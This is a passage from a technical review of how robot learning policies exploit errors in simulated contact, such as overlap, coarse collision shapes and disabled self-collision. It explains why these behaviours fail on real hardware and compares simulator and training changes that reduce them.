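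Isaac Lab can instead divide a part into several convex pieces, which fit more closely but add more shapes to check. Some developers build the robot from just a few boxes, spheres and capsules. These can be too large in some places and too small in others, so a policy might stand on an edge that the real foot lacks, or pass a knee through a gap too small for the real knee.

The same robot can therefore behave differently in different projects. For *LadderMan*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 to climb ladders. They compared several public models of the robot and found that the collision shapes differed substantially. Two models were so simplified that accurate contact with a ladder was difficult to simulate. The researchers started from a third, more detailed model, which still used simple shapes for the shins, hands and feet.

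Simplified collision shapes are often good enough for walking on flat ground, where only the soles need to be accurate. On a ladder, the robot also touches the rungs with its hands and may brush them with its shins. Two of the three real ladders had rungs 8 centimetres deep. If the simulated foot extended 1 centimetre beyond the real one, a policy could learn to rest the robot's weight on that extra centimetre, and the real robot would slip off the rung.

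Zhao and colleagues call collision geometry critical and often overlooked, and report that simple shapes caused noticeable differences between simulation and reality. They did not test this effect separately, so the size of its contribution is unknown. They did test three other components, removing each in turn and running the robot ten times on each ladder. On the first ladder, successful climbs fell from nine to between zero and three.

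A second policy keeps the robot balanced at the top of the ladder while a person controls its arms remotely. The team deliberately switched off contact between the upper body and the ladder when training this policy, to give the arms more room to move. The arm movements came from a library of human motion, so the policy did not control whether the arms reached through the ladder, but its training did not prepare the legs for an arm hitting a rail. On the real robot, the operator can steer the arms around the ladder. The robot adjusted a painting, replaced a light bulb and handed over a box under remote control, though the paper gives no success rates for these tasks.

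## Why these behaviours fail on rigid hardware

When a policy that relied on overlap runs on a real robot, the forces and timing of its contacts change, but the policy keeps issuing commands that suited the simulator. Most of the consequences can be predicted from mechanics. Hardware studies document several of them, usually with policies that nobody had shown to exploit overlap.

### From the simulator to the robot

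In the earlier example with a 5-millisecond time step, a 1-kilogram foot landed at 1 metre per second and left the ground at 1.5 without help from a motor. A real floor returns no more energy than it absorbed, so the leg has to supply the rest. Accelerating the foot from rest to 1.5 metres per second in 10 milliseconds takes 150 newtons, or 30 newton-metres at a joint 20 centimetres away. If the motor cannot produce that, the foot rises late, the next step starts late, and the robot slows down or trips. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* warns that even small errors in contact stiffness can change ground forces and gait timing enough to destabilise a working policy.

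On rigid hardware, a grasping finger stops at the object's surface. The grip force may hardly change. In the earlier example, it was 8.3 newtons with soft contact and would be 10 on a rigid object. But the hand loses the support that came from overlap, because a 50-millimetre block no longer fits into a 46-millimetre gap and a fingertip can no longer pass through the block's edge to hold it from below.

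The contact area also shrinks. The sunken fingertip in the earlier example covered a patch about 11 millimetres across. Two such patches, each pressed with 10 newtons at a friction coefficient of 0.5, can resist a twist of roughly 0.035 newton-metres, which is enough to keep a 150-gram object level when the fingers hold it 2 centimetres from its centre of mass. Two hard fingertips that each touch at a single point offer almost no resistance to this twist, so the real object swings down.

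The same commands can produce different forces in simulation and on hardware. In *Proprioceptive Finger Force Estimation for Reliable Box Manipulation*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) commanded the same three taps on a simulated finger in MuJoCo and on the real finger, with matching controller settings. The measured forces differed from the simulated ones by 5.3 newtons (root mean square). They list contact modelling, flexible hardware and motor response as possible causes. They tested only one finger and one sequence.

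They also tested what happens when real fingers keep closing after contact. With fixed finger commands, their robot placed all ten cardboard boxes on a shelf but split the taped seam on three. When each finger adjusted to its estimated force, the robot again placed all ten and split no seams. A success measure based only on each box's final position would not have detected the damage.

A peg that slid through the rim of a hole in simulation lands on the rim in reality. The arm's target keeps moving down, so the force grows. If the arm tracks its target with a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre and the target descends at 20 millimetres per second, the force rises by 100 newtons every tenth of a second. The peg may slip in the gripper or tilt and wedge, as in most of IndustReal's incomplete real insertions.

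If the policy was trained with self-collision off, a hand that passed through the torso in simulation stops against it on the real robot, up to 30 centimetres from its target. A position controller usually applies its maximum allowed torque when the error is this large, so the arm presses on the body until the command changes or a safety system intervenes. If the legs passed through each other in simulation, the swinging leg hits the supporting leg on the real robot.

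### Shorter contacts and higher forces

To stop a foot, the floor has to deliver a fixed impulse, equal to the foot's mass times its speed. A stiffer contact delivers it in less time and therefore with more force. For an undamped spring of stiffness K, a mass m and an impact speed v:

peak force = v × √(K × m)

contact time = π × √(m / K)

Making the contact 100 times stiffer therefore raises the peak force tenfold and cuts the contact time to a tenth. The table applies this to a 1-kilogram foot landing at 1 metre per second, ignoring gravity. MuJoCo's default contact is damped, so its row comes from the equation for a damped spring.

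| Contact | Deepest overlap or compression | Peak force | Contact time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo default | 7 mm | about 100 N | about 40 ms |
| Spring, 100,000 N/m | 3.2 mm | 316 N | 9.9 ms |
| Spring, 1,000,000 N/m | 1.0 mm | 1,000 N | 3.1 ms |

Contact time matters because a policy acts only at intervals. A policy that makes 50 decisions a second has about two chances to respond during the 40-millisecond contact, but the two harder impacts can be over before its next decision. On a hard floor, a policy that learned to correct its landing during contact would have to get the landing right in advance.

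A simulator with rigid contact can also hide the peak force. If PhysX stops the same foot within one 5-millisecond step, the average force over that step is 200 newtons, whatever the floor is made of. A reward term that penalises the reported force would then depend partly on the time step.

On the robot, gears and bearings carry the peak load. A joint that pushes against an obstacle also heats its motor, because a motor that produces torque without turning converts nearly all its electrical power into heat. This heat grows with the square of the current, so doubling the torque roughly quadruples the heat.

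*QuietWalk* (2026), a study of low-impact walking, reports that excessive impact forces speed up the wear of robot joints and may damage floors. In *TactileStep*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured landing forces with pressure-sensing insoles on a Unitree G1 humanoid. Under an existing policy, the robot landed with a peak force of 695 newtons when it stepped up onto a platform. A policy that sensed the pressure under the robot's feet and had learned to land softly reduced the peak to 356 newtons. In simulation, the two policies had completed the same task in 99.93% and 100% of trials respectively, so the success rate barely distinguished them.

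Real peak forces can be higher or lower than simulated ones. On the platform, the softer policy's simulated peak was 311 newtons, below the real value. On flat ground, its simulated peak was 278 newtons, while the real robot recorded 191. Wang and colleagues measured the peaks slightly differently in the two settings, so the comparison is rough.

Many robots stop before they damage themselves. In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) trained the humanoid AIREC in simulation to lift a person from a bed into a wheelchair, then replayed the movements on the real robot with a 15-kilogram medical mannequin. In simulation, a motor that reached its torque limit stayed at that limit. The real robot halted when the requested torque or the error in a joint's position exceeded the rated value. It often halted while lowering the mannequin, and the team could not fix the problem directly.

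### Real impacts in three simulators

*Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) gives the most direct comparison of these engines with real impacts. It used 550 recorded throws of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. For each engine, an optimiser searched for the stiffness, damping and friction that best reproduced the cube's path.

| Engine | Fitted stiffness | Fitted friction | Position error (share of cube width) | Rotation error |
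|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 10,800 N/m | 0.10 | 13.5% | 16.5° |
| MuJoCo | 3,300 N/(kg·m) | 0.22 | 25.1% | 21.7° |
| Bullet | 1,800 N/m | 0.36 | 14.9% | 16.5° |

(The original journal version misprinted the Bullet settings, and the table uses the corrected ones.)

The cube and table were the same in every case, so the differences in stiffness come from the engines. Part of the difference comes from units, because MuJoCo's stiffness is per kilogram. Dividing the other two figures by the cube's 0.37 kilograms gives about 29,000 for Drake and 4,900 for Bullet, which puts MuJoCo last instead of second. This conversion is rough, because when the cube lands on a corner, the effective mass at the contact is less than its full mass.

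Each engine also uses the stiffness differently. In Drake, it is the stiffness of a spring that produces the contact force. MuJoCo uses it to set how quickly overlapping bodies should accelerate apart, and Bullet uses it only to correct the overlap that its rigid solver leaves behind. Copying a fitted stiffness from one engine to another would therefore not reproduce the same material. A tilt test on the real cube gave a friction coefficient of 0.18, but each engine needed a different value to compensate for the rest of its contact model.

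MuJoCo's best fit still had longer contacts, lower peak forces and deeper penetration than the other two engines. Its fitted stiffness was close to the default (about 2,600 by the earlier formula), but its damping was less than half the default, which made the simulated cube bouncier. Acosta and colleagues found no setting that improved MuJoCo's average accuracy further, and shortening the time step below 0.7 milliseconds did not help any engine.

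They repeated the test in Drake and MuJoCo with 22 landings by Cassie, a two-legged robot, using only the 50 milliseconds around each impact. Both engines reproduced the robot's main motion well over a wide range of settings. MuJoCo's accuracy hardly depended on its stiffness, possibly because damping supplied most of the force in such a short window. The researchers conclude that users can reproduce the main motion without extensively identifying contact parameters.

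A wide range of acceptable settings helps when testing controllers, but it also means that the recorded motion is weak evidence of the depth and force of the contact, which an exploit depends on. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026), researchers placed one foot of a legged robot on a force plate and made the body rock, in simulation and in reality. The error in the rocking speed stayed below 5% of its range in all four versions of the simulator, but the researchers concluded that similar body motion does not guarantee similar ground forces.

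The cube results describe the engines as they were in 2021. Acosta and colleagues left out Isaac Gym because users could not yet change how soft its contacts were, and its accuracy on their data was poor. Newer PhysX versions let users choose a springy contact. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* says that PhysX 5.4.0 also changed a threshold that had made version 5.3.1 report false overlaps of about 2 centimetres at thin walls. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026) cites a 2023 method for soft contact and the Newton engine of 2025.

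### A fixed wheelchair and softened ground

Two recent humanoid studies show policies running into contact conditions they had not trained for. Neither is a pure penetration exploit.

In AIREC's bed-to-wheelchair transfer, Miller and colleagues fixed the wheelchair in place in the simulator, and some policies pushed hard on it to help position the person. A real chair would have tipped. An empty 15-kilogram chair with wheels 50 centimetres apart starts to tip sideways when pushed at a height of 70 centimetres with a force of about 53 newtons, roughly a third of the mannequin's weight.

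The policies exploited a body's immobility rather than penetration, so perfectly rigid contact would have allowed the same behaviour. The team prevented this behaviour by enlarging the chair's collision shapes in simulation, so that the movements kept the real robot clear of the chair. AIREC's motor controller also behaved differently from the simulated one, so the team replayed the movements at a third of their original speed. The same replay sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

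In the second study, *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), Cha, Cha and colleagues trained walking policies in Isaac Gym for TOCABI, a 100-kilogram humanoid, and tested them in MuJoCo on softer ground than in training. They raised the ground's time constant to 0.1 seconds, which makes contact 25 times softer than the default. They also made the terrain rough and changed the shape and mass of the feet.

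They compared three kinds of training, with three policies each, over 60 seconds of walking:

- Policies trained with random variation in friction, mass and similar settings all fell within 6 seconds.
- Of those trained with random forces at the joints, one fell after 12 seconds and another after 52.
- All three policies trained with disturbances that depended on the robot's state kept walking, though at an average of 0.47 metres per second instead of the requested 0.8.

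The real robot showed a similar pattern. All three groups of policies walked on the laboratory floor. The team then fitted different feet and extra batteries and sent the robot across a gym mat 6 centimetres thick. Every policy from the first group fell, while every policy from the third crossed it.

There is no evidence that the policies that fell had been exploiting an error in simulated contact. The tests also changed several things at once, so they do not isolate the effect of softness. But they show that a policy can fail on ground softer than its training ground, so making simulated contact as hard as possible is not a general solution.

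### When soft contact is accurate

Many of the parts that robots use to touch the world really are soft, as MuJoCo's developers argue. Acosta and colleagues found that Cassie's landings took tens of milliseconds to settle, perhaps because of its rubber foot pads, and said simulators should model this. A policy that waits for such a foot to settle would be using a real property of the robot.

Fingertips are often padded too. *Factorized Tactile Representation and Control for Sim-to-Real Manipulation* (2026) simulates the soft touch-sensing pads of a two-fingered gripper and checks the pad model in separate grasping tests with flat punches 4 and 6 millimetres wide and spheres with radii of 5 and 20 millimetres. A model that matches both small and large shapes is more trustworthy than one tuned to a single object, although the paper does not measure the real contact area directly.

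Sand is soft in a different way. In *Simulating Robotic Locomotion in Sand* (2026), Brown, Treers and Daltorio compared several ground models with a real six-legged robot weighing 4 kilograms, which walked through a sandbox with and without extra weights. They first tried MuJoCo's own contact settings:

- With soft contact, they lowered the initial impedance from 0.9 to 0.01 and spread its rise over 80 millimetres instead of 1. They could tune this model to match how far the feet sank but could not use it to predict the sinkage, and it overestimated the robot's speed.
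- With rigid ground and ordinary friction, the feet did not sink, and the simulated speeds did not match the measured ones.
- With rigid ground that was almost frictionless, the speed came within 5% of the measurements, but the feet still did not sink.

The researchers then replaced MuJoCo's ground contact with a model made for sand. It divides each leg's surface into small plates and calculates the force on each from its depth, area, angle and direction of motion. They measured the sand's resistance separately by pushing a plate into it. When the robot carried no extra weight, the model predicted walking distance and sinkage to within 7%, although it ran about ten times slower than MuJoCo's own contact model.

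After the foot sinks, MuJoCo's contact keeps pushing it back toward the surface, as rubber would. Sand gives way as a leg sweeps through it and resists only the surfaces that press into it. Lowering the contact stiffness can make the foot sink to the right depth, but the horizontal forces that move the robot forward will still be wrong.

Soft contact is therefore most likely to be accurate under these conditions:

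- Someone has measured the stiffness of the actual pair of materials, over the range of forces that the policy will use.
- The simulated stiffness does not change when only the mass behind the surface changes. MuJoCo users have to adjust the settings themselves to achieve this.
- The material springs back before the next contact, as firm rubber usually does and sand does not.
- The time step is short enough for several steps to fall within one contact.

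*Physical AI* points out that even a simulator with no overlap needs measured values for the stiffness, damping and friction of a particular sponge before anyone can trust the forces it calculates.

Some policies also transfer well when the simulator's contact model has not been fitted to the real robot. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) matched only the simulated joints and a time delay to the real robots, using about 20 seconds of leg movements in the air, and left foot stiffness for future work. With the resulting policies, the robots ran at about 3 metres per second, balanced on two legs and climbed stairs.

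### A test for harm

Overlap is harmful if the behaviour stops working when the depth and duration of the overlap are limited to what the real materials allow. To test this, an engineer can press the real parts together, measure how far they compress under a known force, and calculate the contact time from the stiffness. The engineer then sets the simulated contact to match, shortens the time step if necessary, and reruns the unchanged policy.

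The soft rubber ball from the earlier comparison compresses by 2.7 millimetres under 50 newtons, and its contact time with a fingertip of 0.1 kilograms effective mass would be roughly 7 milliseconds. With MuJoCo's default settings, the same fingertip would sink 10 millimetres under that load. A grasp that needs 2 millimetres of overlap could therefore work on the real ball, but one that needs 8 would fail. Steel compresses by only about 0.002 millimetres, so a policy that needs a steel peg to sink 1 millimetre into the rim of its hole would also fail.

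The replay check from the first section would miss the steel peg's overlap if the engineer changed only the time step and the solver tolerances, because MuJoCo can solve its soft contact equations accurately and still allow far more overlap than steel would.

SimuGuard, the auditing tool in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, reproduces a recorded episode exactly, then reruns it with one contact setting changed. Repeating the recorded actions isolates the effect of that setting. Letting the policy react to the changed contact in a fresh run gives a better idea of whether the policy could cope.

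Stiffer contact can cause faults of its own, so a failure in the rerun does not show that the policy depended on soft contact if the solver threw the object out. SimuGuard tested how engines remove an overlap by placing a can in a basket in 300 different poses. MuJoCo threw the can out in 5% of them with the default time constant of 20 milliseconds, and in 42% at the stiffer setting of 8 milliseconds.

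The test also covers only the contact settings, so it would not detect a wheelchair fixed in place or disabled self-collision. A policy that passes may still fail on hardware because of the robot's motors or sensors.

Measuring only task success may miss damage, as the split boxes showed. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulator for industrial robot tasks, proposes also measuring impact impulse, peak pressure, accumulated slip and the sideways force during insertion. Nobody has yet established which of these measures reliably distinguishes damaging contact from the force a task requires.

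## Simulation and training changes that reduce the exploits

Engineers can make contact exploits less rewarding by changing the simulator's settings, the training procedure or the contact model. Settings are the easiest to change, but each affects only some kinds of overlap, and several make other faults worse.

### Shorter time steps and stiffer contacts

Shorter time steps make it harder for fast objects to cross thin walls, and they reduce the surplus energy a simulated spring gains because its force is updated only once per step. In MuJoCo, they reduce the overlap under a steady load only if the user also lowers the contact's time constant, which must be at least twice the time step. Halving the time step doubles the number of physics steps per simulated second, so training can take up to twice as long.

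Halving both the time step and the contact time constant cuts the overlap to about a quarter. For a robot link pressed against a wall with 50 newtons, the smallest permitted overlap falls from about 0.17 millimetres with a 2-millisecond step to 0.04 with a 1-millisecond step. Switching off MuJoCo's safeguard, which limits how short the time constant can be, is a poor substitute for shortening the step. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* switched it off with a 4-millisecond step, and the simulation diverged at time constants of 4 and 1 milliseconds.

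Stiffer contact does not always need much more computation. *CENIC* (2025) dropped a model of Spot, a four-legged robot, onto the ground in simulation with a 1-millisecond time step. With default settings, MuJoCo took 7,613 solver iterations and let the robot sink by up to 31 millimetres. CENIC's method took 19% more iterations (9,056) and limited the depth to 6.4 millimetres, about a fifth as much. However, iterations may not take equally long in the two programs, and the test compared speed rather than accuracy.

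A user can find a suitable time step by shortening it until the result stops changing. *Generalized Task-Driven Design of Soft Robots via Reduced-Order FEM-based Surrogate Modeling* (2026) did this for a soft gripper in PyBullet. The height to which the gripper lifted an object settled at 2,400 steps per second, ten times PyBullet's default, and shorter steps mostly added run time. Longer steps made the lift too low, so in this case the error would have understated a policy's performance.

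The simulator can also shorten its time steps only when necessary. *Alloy* (2026), an engine that combines separate solvers for different materials, uses short steps where a stiff contact joins light objects. It also adds up the work done wherever two solvers interact. If that work is out of proportion to the energy in the scene, the engine reruns the control period with a shorter step. This check targets gaits that gain energy from overlap, but it covers only contacts between solvers, so it would not detect the problem between a foot and a floor in the same solver.

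Faster contact calculations can offset some of the time added by the extra steps. *ComFree-Sim* (Borse, Xie and colleagues, 2026) computes each contact force from a formula instead of solving for all the forces together. In scenes with many contacts, it ran two to three times as fast as MuJoCo Warp. The user still chooses the stiffness and damping, so it does not prevent overlap by itself.

### Solver passes and the cap on separation speed

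More solver iterations reduce leftover overlap in PhysX and Bullet, but they do not help if the bodies already overlap deeply. In the test that placed a can in a basket in 300 poses, *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* raised PhysX's position iterations from 10 to 32 and its velocity iterations from 1 to 8. PhysX threw the can out about as often as before but nearly twice as fast, probably because the extra iterations carried out the penetration correction more completely.

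Lowering the cap on separation speed worked much better:

| PhysX setting | Poses in which the can flew out | Median distance | Time to remove the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own settings | 91% | 155 cm | 2.6 ms |
| Cap of 1 m/s | 65% | 10 cm | 16.5 ms |
| Cap of 0.1 m/s | 0% | 3.7 cm | 169 ms |

The last column shows how much longer bodies stay inside each other when the cap is low. With the lowest cap, they overlap for about a sixth of a second.

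A cap can also interfere with ordinary contact. When the researchers kept the 1-metre-per-second cap on throughout new episodes, one policy's success at placing an object in a basket fell from 90% to 50%. Limiting only the ejected can's speed, and only for a fraction of a second around the fault, changed none of the 133 fault-free control episodes. This narrower limit would be hard to use in training, because the researchers applied it to recordings in which they already knew when the fault would occur.

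### Finer collision shapes

Accurate shapes matter most in assembly. *CRISP* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) simulated a peg 5 centimetres wide entering a tight hole and measured the average overlap during insertion. MuJoCo, Isaac Sim and one version of the paper's own engine used signed distance fields, which give the distance from any point to an object's surface. A second version of the engine used smooth shapes designed for pegs and ring-shaped holes. The figures for CRISP come from its more accurate solver.

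| Tolerance | MuJoCo | Isaac Sim | CRISP, distance fields | CRISP, specialised shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 mm | 0.76 mm | 0.05 mm | 0.15 mm | 0.04 mm |
| 0.10 mm | 1.35 mm | 0.02 mm | 0.11 mm | 0.03 mm |
| 0.05 mm | 1.33 mm | Insertion failed | 0.08 mm | 0.04 mm |

The last two columns use the same solver, so the better shapes alone cut the overlap by about half to three-quarters. MuJoCo's average overlap was several times the tolerance. Lee and colleagues attribute this to both its soft contacts and its collision detection, which can miss contact points on such shapes. They did not test learned policies, but with an overlap this large, a policy would gain little by aligning the peg accurately.

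The grid of small cells in which Isaac Sim stores its distance fields was too coarse for the tightest hole. But dividing an object into more pieces could create faults that a coarser model would not have. PhysX 5.3.1 incorrectly handled small pieces of the basket's thin wall, which caused the false overlaps that threw the can out of the basket.

Better shapes make it harder to pass through objects. They also remove one of the reasons for switching self-collision off.

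### Penalties and early endings

Training can discourage overlap without changing the physics. IndustReal's simulation-aware policy update reduces the reward when parts overlap deeply. Other methods penalise contact force, as *Tac2Real* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does when training a robot to insert a peg by touch.

Because force rises with depth in soft contact, penalising forces above 20 newtons in the wall example would discourage overlaps deeper than 0.8 millimetres. But it would also discourage a robot from pushing that hard when the task requires it, so a direct measure of depth is more selective.

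A force penalty also needs accurate force readings. Isaac Lab says that an optional stabilisation pass in PhysX corrupts these readings, and recommends the pass only below 30 steps per second. However, its manipulation example turns the pass on at 120 steps per second. Pairs of bodies that the solver ignores still need a separate geometric check, like the one in PiHand.

Episodes can end on any unwanted contact. Abuelsamen describes DyDexHandover, a system for passing objects between two arms, which restarts the episode if an arm hits its surroundings or itself. This deters collisions only if the policy would gain reward on average by continuing. If it loses reward at every step, for example through an effort penalty, it may learn to collide to end the episode early.

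### Randomising contact stiffness and damping

Many researchers vary physical parameters between episodes so that a policy cannot depend on one exact value. Varying contact parameters such as stiffness should disrupt an exploit that needs precise timing or a particular penetration depth, but it will not remove an exploit that works at every stiffness in the range.

In the earlier example, a 1-kilogram foot lands at 1 metre per second, with a 5-millisecond time step and no damping. If it meets the surface at the start of a step, it leaves at 1.19 metres per second with a ground stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre, 1.5 with 100,000 and 2.75 with 150,000. A policy trained on all three would gain energy at every stiffness. The error comes from the long time step, which randomising the stiffness does not change.

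The same applies to depth. If a user varies MuJoCo's time constant between 0.015 and 0.03 seconds, the link pressed against the wall sinks in by 1.1 to 4.5 millimetres. A policy that needs 1 millimetre of overlap therefore succeeds throughout training but would fail on a real steel wall.

Including some nearly rigid episodes would expose a policy's dependence on soft contact, but perhaps not often enough to change its behavior. Suppose a proper insertion succeeds 70% of the time, while pushing through the wall always works in soft episodes and never in rigid ones. If 10% of the episodes are rigid, pushing through succeeds 90% of the time and remains the better strategy. Proper insertion becomes better only when more than 30% are rigid. Even then, a policy that can sense the difference could still push through the wall in soft episodes and insert properly in rigid ones.

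Tac2Real suggests that correcting contact errors in a simulator can matter more than randomising the simulation. Yan and colleagues first tuned the friction and contact stiffness in Isaac Lab until simulated touch readings matched real ones. They then randomised friction, controller settings, starting positions and sensor noise, but not contact stiffness. On the real robot, the policy succeeded in 91.7% of trials with both steps, 76.7% without the randomisation and 25% without the tuning.

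### A barrier that prevents overlap

Incremental potential contact (IPC) gives two surfaces an energy that rises without limit as the gap between them closes. For a gap g and a chosen range G, the usual formula is

energy = −(g − G)² × ln(g / G) when g is less than G, and 0 otherwise

Compared with its strength at half the range, the resulting force is about ten times stronger at a tenth of the range and about 90 times stronger at a hundredth. At each time step, the simulator looks for positions that minimise the sum of this energy, the deformation energy, and terms for inertia and friction. Before accepting a trial movement, the standard method checks the whole path and shortens the movement if two surfaces would meet.

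The method therefore prevents a policy from getting a push from overlapping bodies or moving one body through another. It applies a small force across a gap between bodies instead of letting them overlap, and the user can choose the size of the gap. It does not prevent these exploits between a pair of bodies if the user has told the simulator to ignore contact between them.

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* ran 13 difficult scenes in a version of IPC for rigid bodies. The bodies always stayed at least 0.09 millimetres apart, and none moved much faster than free fall would allow. MuJoCo also kept speeds within that limit in every scene. PhysX did so in all but one, in which a heavy cube landed on a light one. The cubes overlapped by 32 millimetres, and the light one shot out at 63 metres per second.

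IPC's main drawback is computing time, as with the slow intersection-free solver in Factory's nut-and-bolt comparison.

### Midas against Bullet

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Midas*, built a robot simulator on IPC and compared it with Bullet in several precise tasks:

- A gripper inserted beams into a notch 10 millimetres wide. Midas handled beams 5, 9 and 9.9 millimetres wide. Bullet managed only the first, because it surrounded each part with a fixed 1-millimetre margin.
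- A gripper lifted a cup with walls 2 millimetres thick. In Bullet, one jaw went right through the wall, and the cup stayed stuck when the gripper opened. In Midas, the jaws stayed outside the wall even with ten times the force.
- A gripper pushed a USB stick into a port. Midas completed the insertion, but Bullet did not, even though the researchers had divided the parts into many convex pieces.

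The researchers also trained policies in both simulators, Midas and Bullet, to lower a cylinder into a hole with 5 millimetres of room on every side. After about 20 rounds of training, the Midas policy succeeded more than 90% of the time and the Bullet policy about 75%. In 200 tests of each policy, 95% of the cylinders inserted in Bullet ended up in positions that a solid cylinder could not occupy, compared with none in Midas.

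A policy that usually succeeds by reaching impossible positions comes close to a contact exploit in the sense used here. But Chen and colleagues do not report how deep the overlaps were or whether they became more common during training. They also did not run the Bullet policy in Midas, which would have shown whether it needed the overlap. Poorly matched collision shapes could have produced some of the impossible positions.

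With the clearance reduced to 1 millimetre, the Midas policy succeeded in 85% of tests and the Bullet policy in 2%, so overlap did not make the harder task easier to learn. Bullet's collision margin may explain its policy's low success rate, since the margin would have filled the remaining gap. The paper reports no run times or tests on a real robot.

### Tac2Real and simulated touch

Yan and colleagues used IPC only for the soft gel of a camera-based touch sensor in the robot's fingertips. Isaac Lab simulated the peg and its socket with ordinary compliant contact, so the peg could still sink into the socket wall.

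They compared IPC with TacSL, which treats the gel as rigid and calculates a spring-and-damper force from how far an object penetrates it. In simulation, the two policies had success rates of 77.6% and 78.9%. On the real robot, the IPC policy inserted the peg in 55 of 60 trials and the TacSL policy in 9. The real trials used smaller tilts of the peg than the simulation, which may be why the IPC policy succeeded more often on the real robot than in simulation.

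The TacSL policy had probably learned to respond to touch patterns that the real gel does not produce, which is a sensing error rather than an exploit. The comparison may also have disadvantaged TacSL, because the researchers used its simulated forces in place of the marker movements that the real sensor measures.

A less exact solver suited to graphics processors made IPC fast enough for training. On 16 graphics cards, it produced 4,465 frames per second for 4,096 simulated sensors, or about one frame per second per sensor if that figure is a total. TacSL was faster. Training with IPC on 512 copies of the scene used 64 cards, so simulating every contact this way would take a lot of hardware.

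### Pressure fields

Pressure-field contact allows overlap but calculates the force from the whole overlapping region instead of a few points. Elandt, Drumwright and colleagues introduced it in 2019 for objects that are nominally rigid. Drake calls its version hydroelastic contact, and Newton offers one too. The calculation has three steps:

1. The software fills an object with an imaginary pressure that is zero at the surface and rises towards the middle.
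2. When two such objects overlap, it finds the surface inside the overlap where their pressures are equal.
3. It adds up the pressure over that surface to obtain the total force and the resistance to tilting. Friction over the same area resists sliding and twisting.

Suppose the pressure inside a block rises to 10 megapascals over a depth of 10 millimetres. A rigid, flat-ended peg pressed in with 50 newtons sinks 0.5 millimetres if its end is 1 square centimetre, and 0.125 millimetres if its end is 4 square centimetres. The depth depends on the contact area, as it does for real materials, whereas in MuJoCo it depends on the mass behind the contact.

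This should make simulated grasps more realistic, because the grip changes smoothly as the contact patch grows. A policy can still sink deeper by pressing harder. If the user chooses too soft a material, a peg can still cut into the side of its hole, but a stiffer material may require shorter time steps.

### Learning collisions from ten real impacts

He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, replaced MuJoCo's calculation of short impacts with a small neural network. The network predicts how two objects will move after a collision from how they moved before it. They trained it in three stages:

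1. They simulated 100,000 collisions in MuJoCo with different speeds, impact points, friction and damping, and trained the network to reproduce the results.
2. They recorded ten real collisions with motion-capture cameras. Keeping the network fixed, they adjusted the friction and damping values it received until its predictions fitted the recordings as well as possible.
3. They updated the network itself on the same recordings, stopping after ten small steps so that it would not simply memorise them.

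In the tests, a robot arm held one block and struck another across a table. For a half-cylinder, the network predicted 76% of collisions to within 10%, compared with 64% for MuJoCo and 42% for a network trained only on the ten recordings. The gains for square and triangular blocks were 5 percentage points each. Searching for the best single strike took 42 to 48% less time than with MuJoCo alone.

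He and colleagues then trained policies to drive the half-cylinder along three routes with repeated strikes. On the real robot, the policy trained with the network completed 18 of 30 attempts, and the one trained in MuJoCo completed 7.

The experiments did not measure overlap, so they do not show that the MuJoCo policy had exploited it. During an impact, the network removes the link between penetration depth and separation speed, which could prevent some energy gains. But the training described in the paper does not stop the network from predicting more energy after an impact than the objects had before it. A policy could also learn to cause collisions that the network predicts badly, as happened with the learned simulators of ANYmal D. MuJoCo still simulates grasping, pushing and other lasting contacts, and each new pair of shapes needs its own network.

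### The changes compared

The middle columns give the expected effect on each form of exploit. Apart from the measurements above, they follow from how the methods work.

| Change | Force or energy from overlap | Passing through objects | Switched-off contacts | Cost or remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter time steps | Less energy from sampled springs | Less tunnelling | No effect | More computation; steady overlap in MuJoCo remains |
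| Stiffer contacts | Less depth | Harder to push through | No effect | May need shorter steps; can throw objects out |
| More solver passes | Less leftover overlap | Harder to push through | No effect | Deep overlaps can still eject objects |
| Lower speed cap | Less energy | May make it easier | No effect | Overlap lasts longer; some tasks fail |
| Finer collision shapes | Some benefit | Strong benefit in tight assembly | Less reason to disable contact | More contacts; small pieces can cause faults |
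| Depth penalties or endings | Discourage it | Discourage it | Work with a geometric check | Can hinder learning |
| Randomised contact | Disrupts precise timing | Little effect if every value is too soft | No effect | The range must include realistic contact |
| IPC | Prevents overlap | Prevents it | No effect | Heavy computation |
| Pressure fields | More realistic force | Depends on the chosen stiffness | No effect | Overlap remains |
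| CLASH | May help during impacts | Not tested | No effect | New network for each pair of shapes; its errors are open to exploitation |
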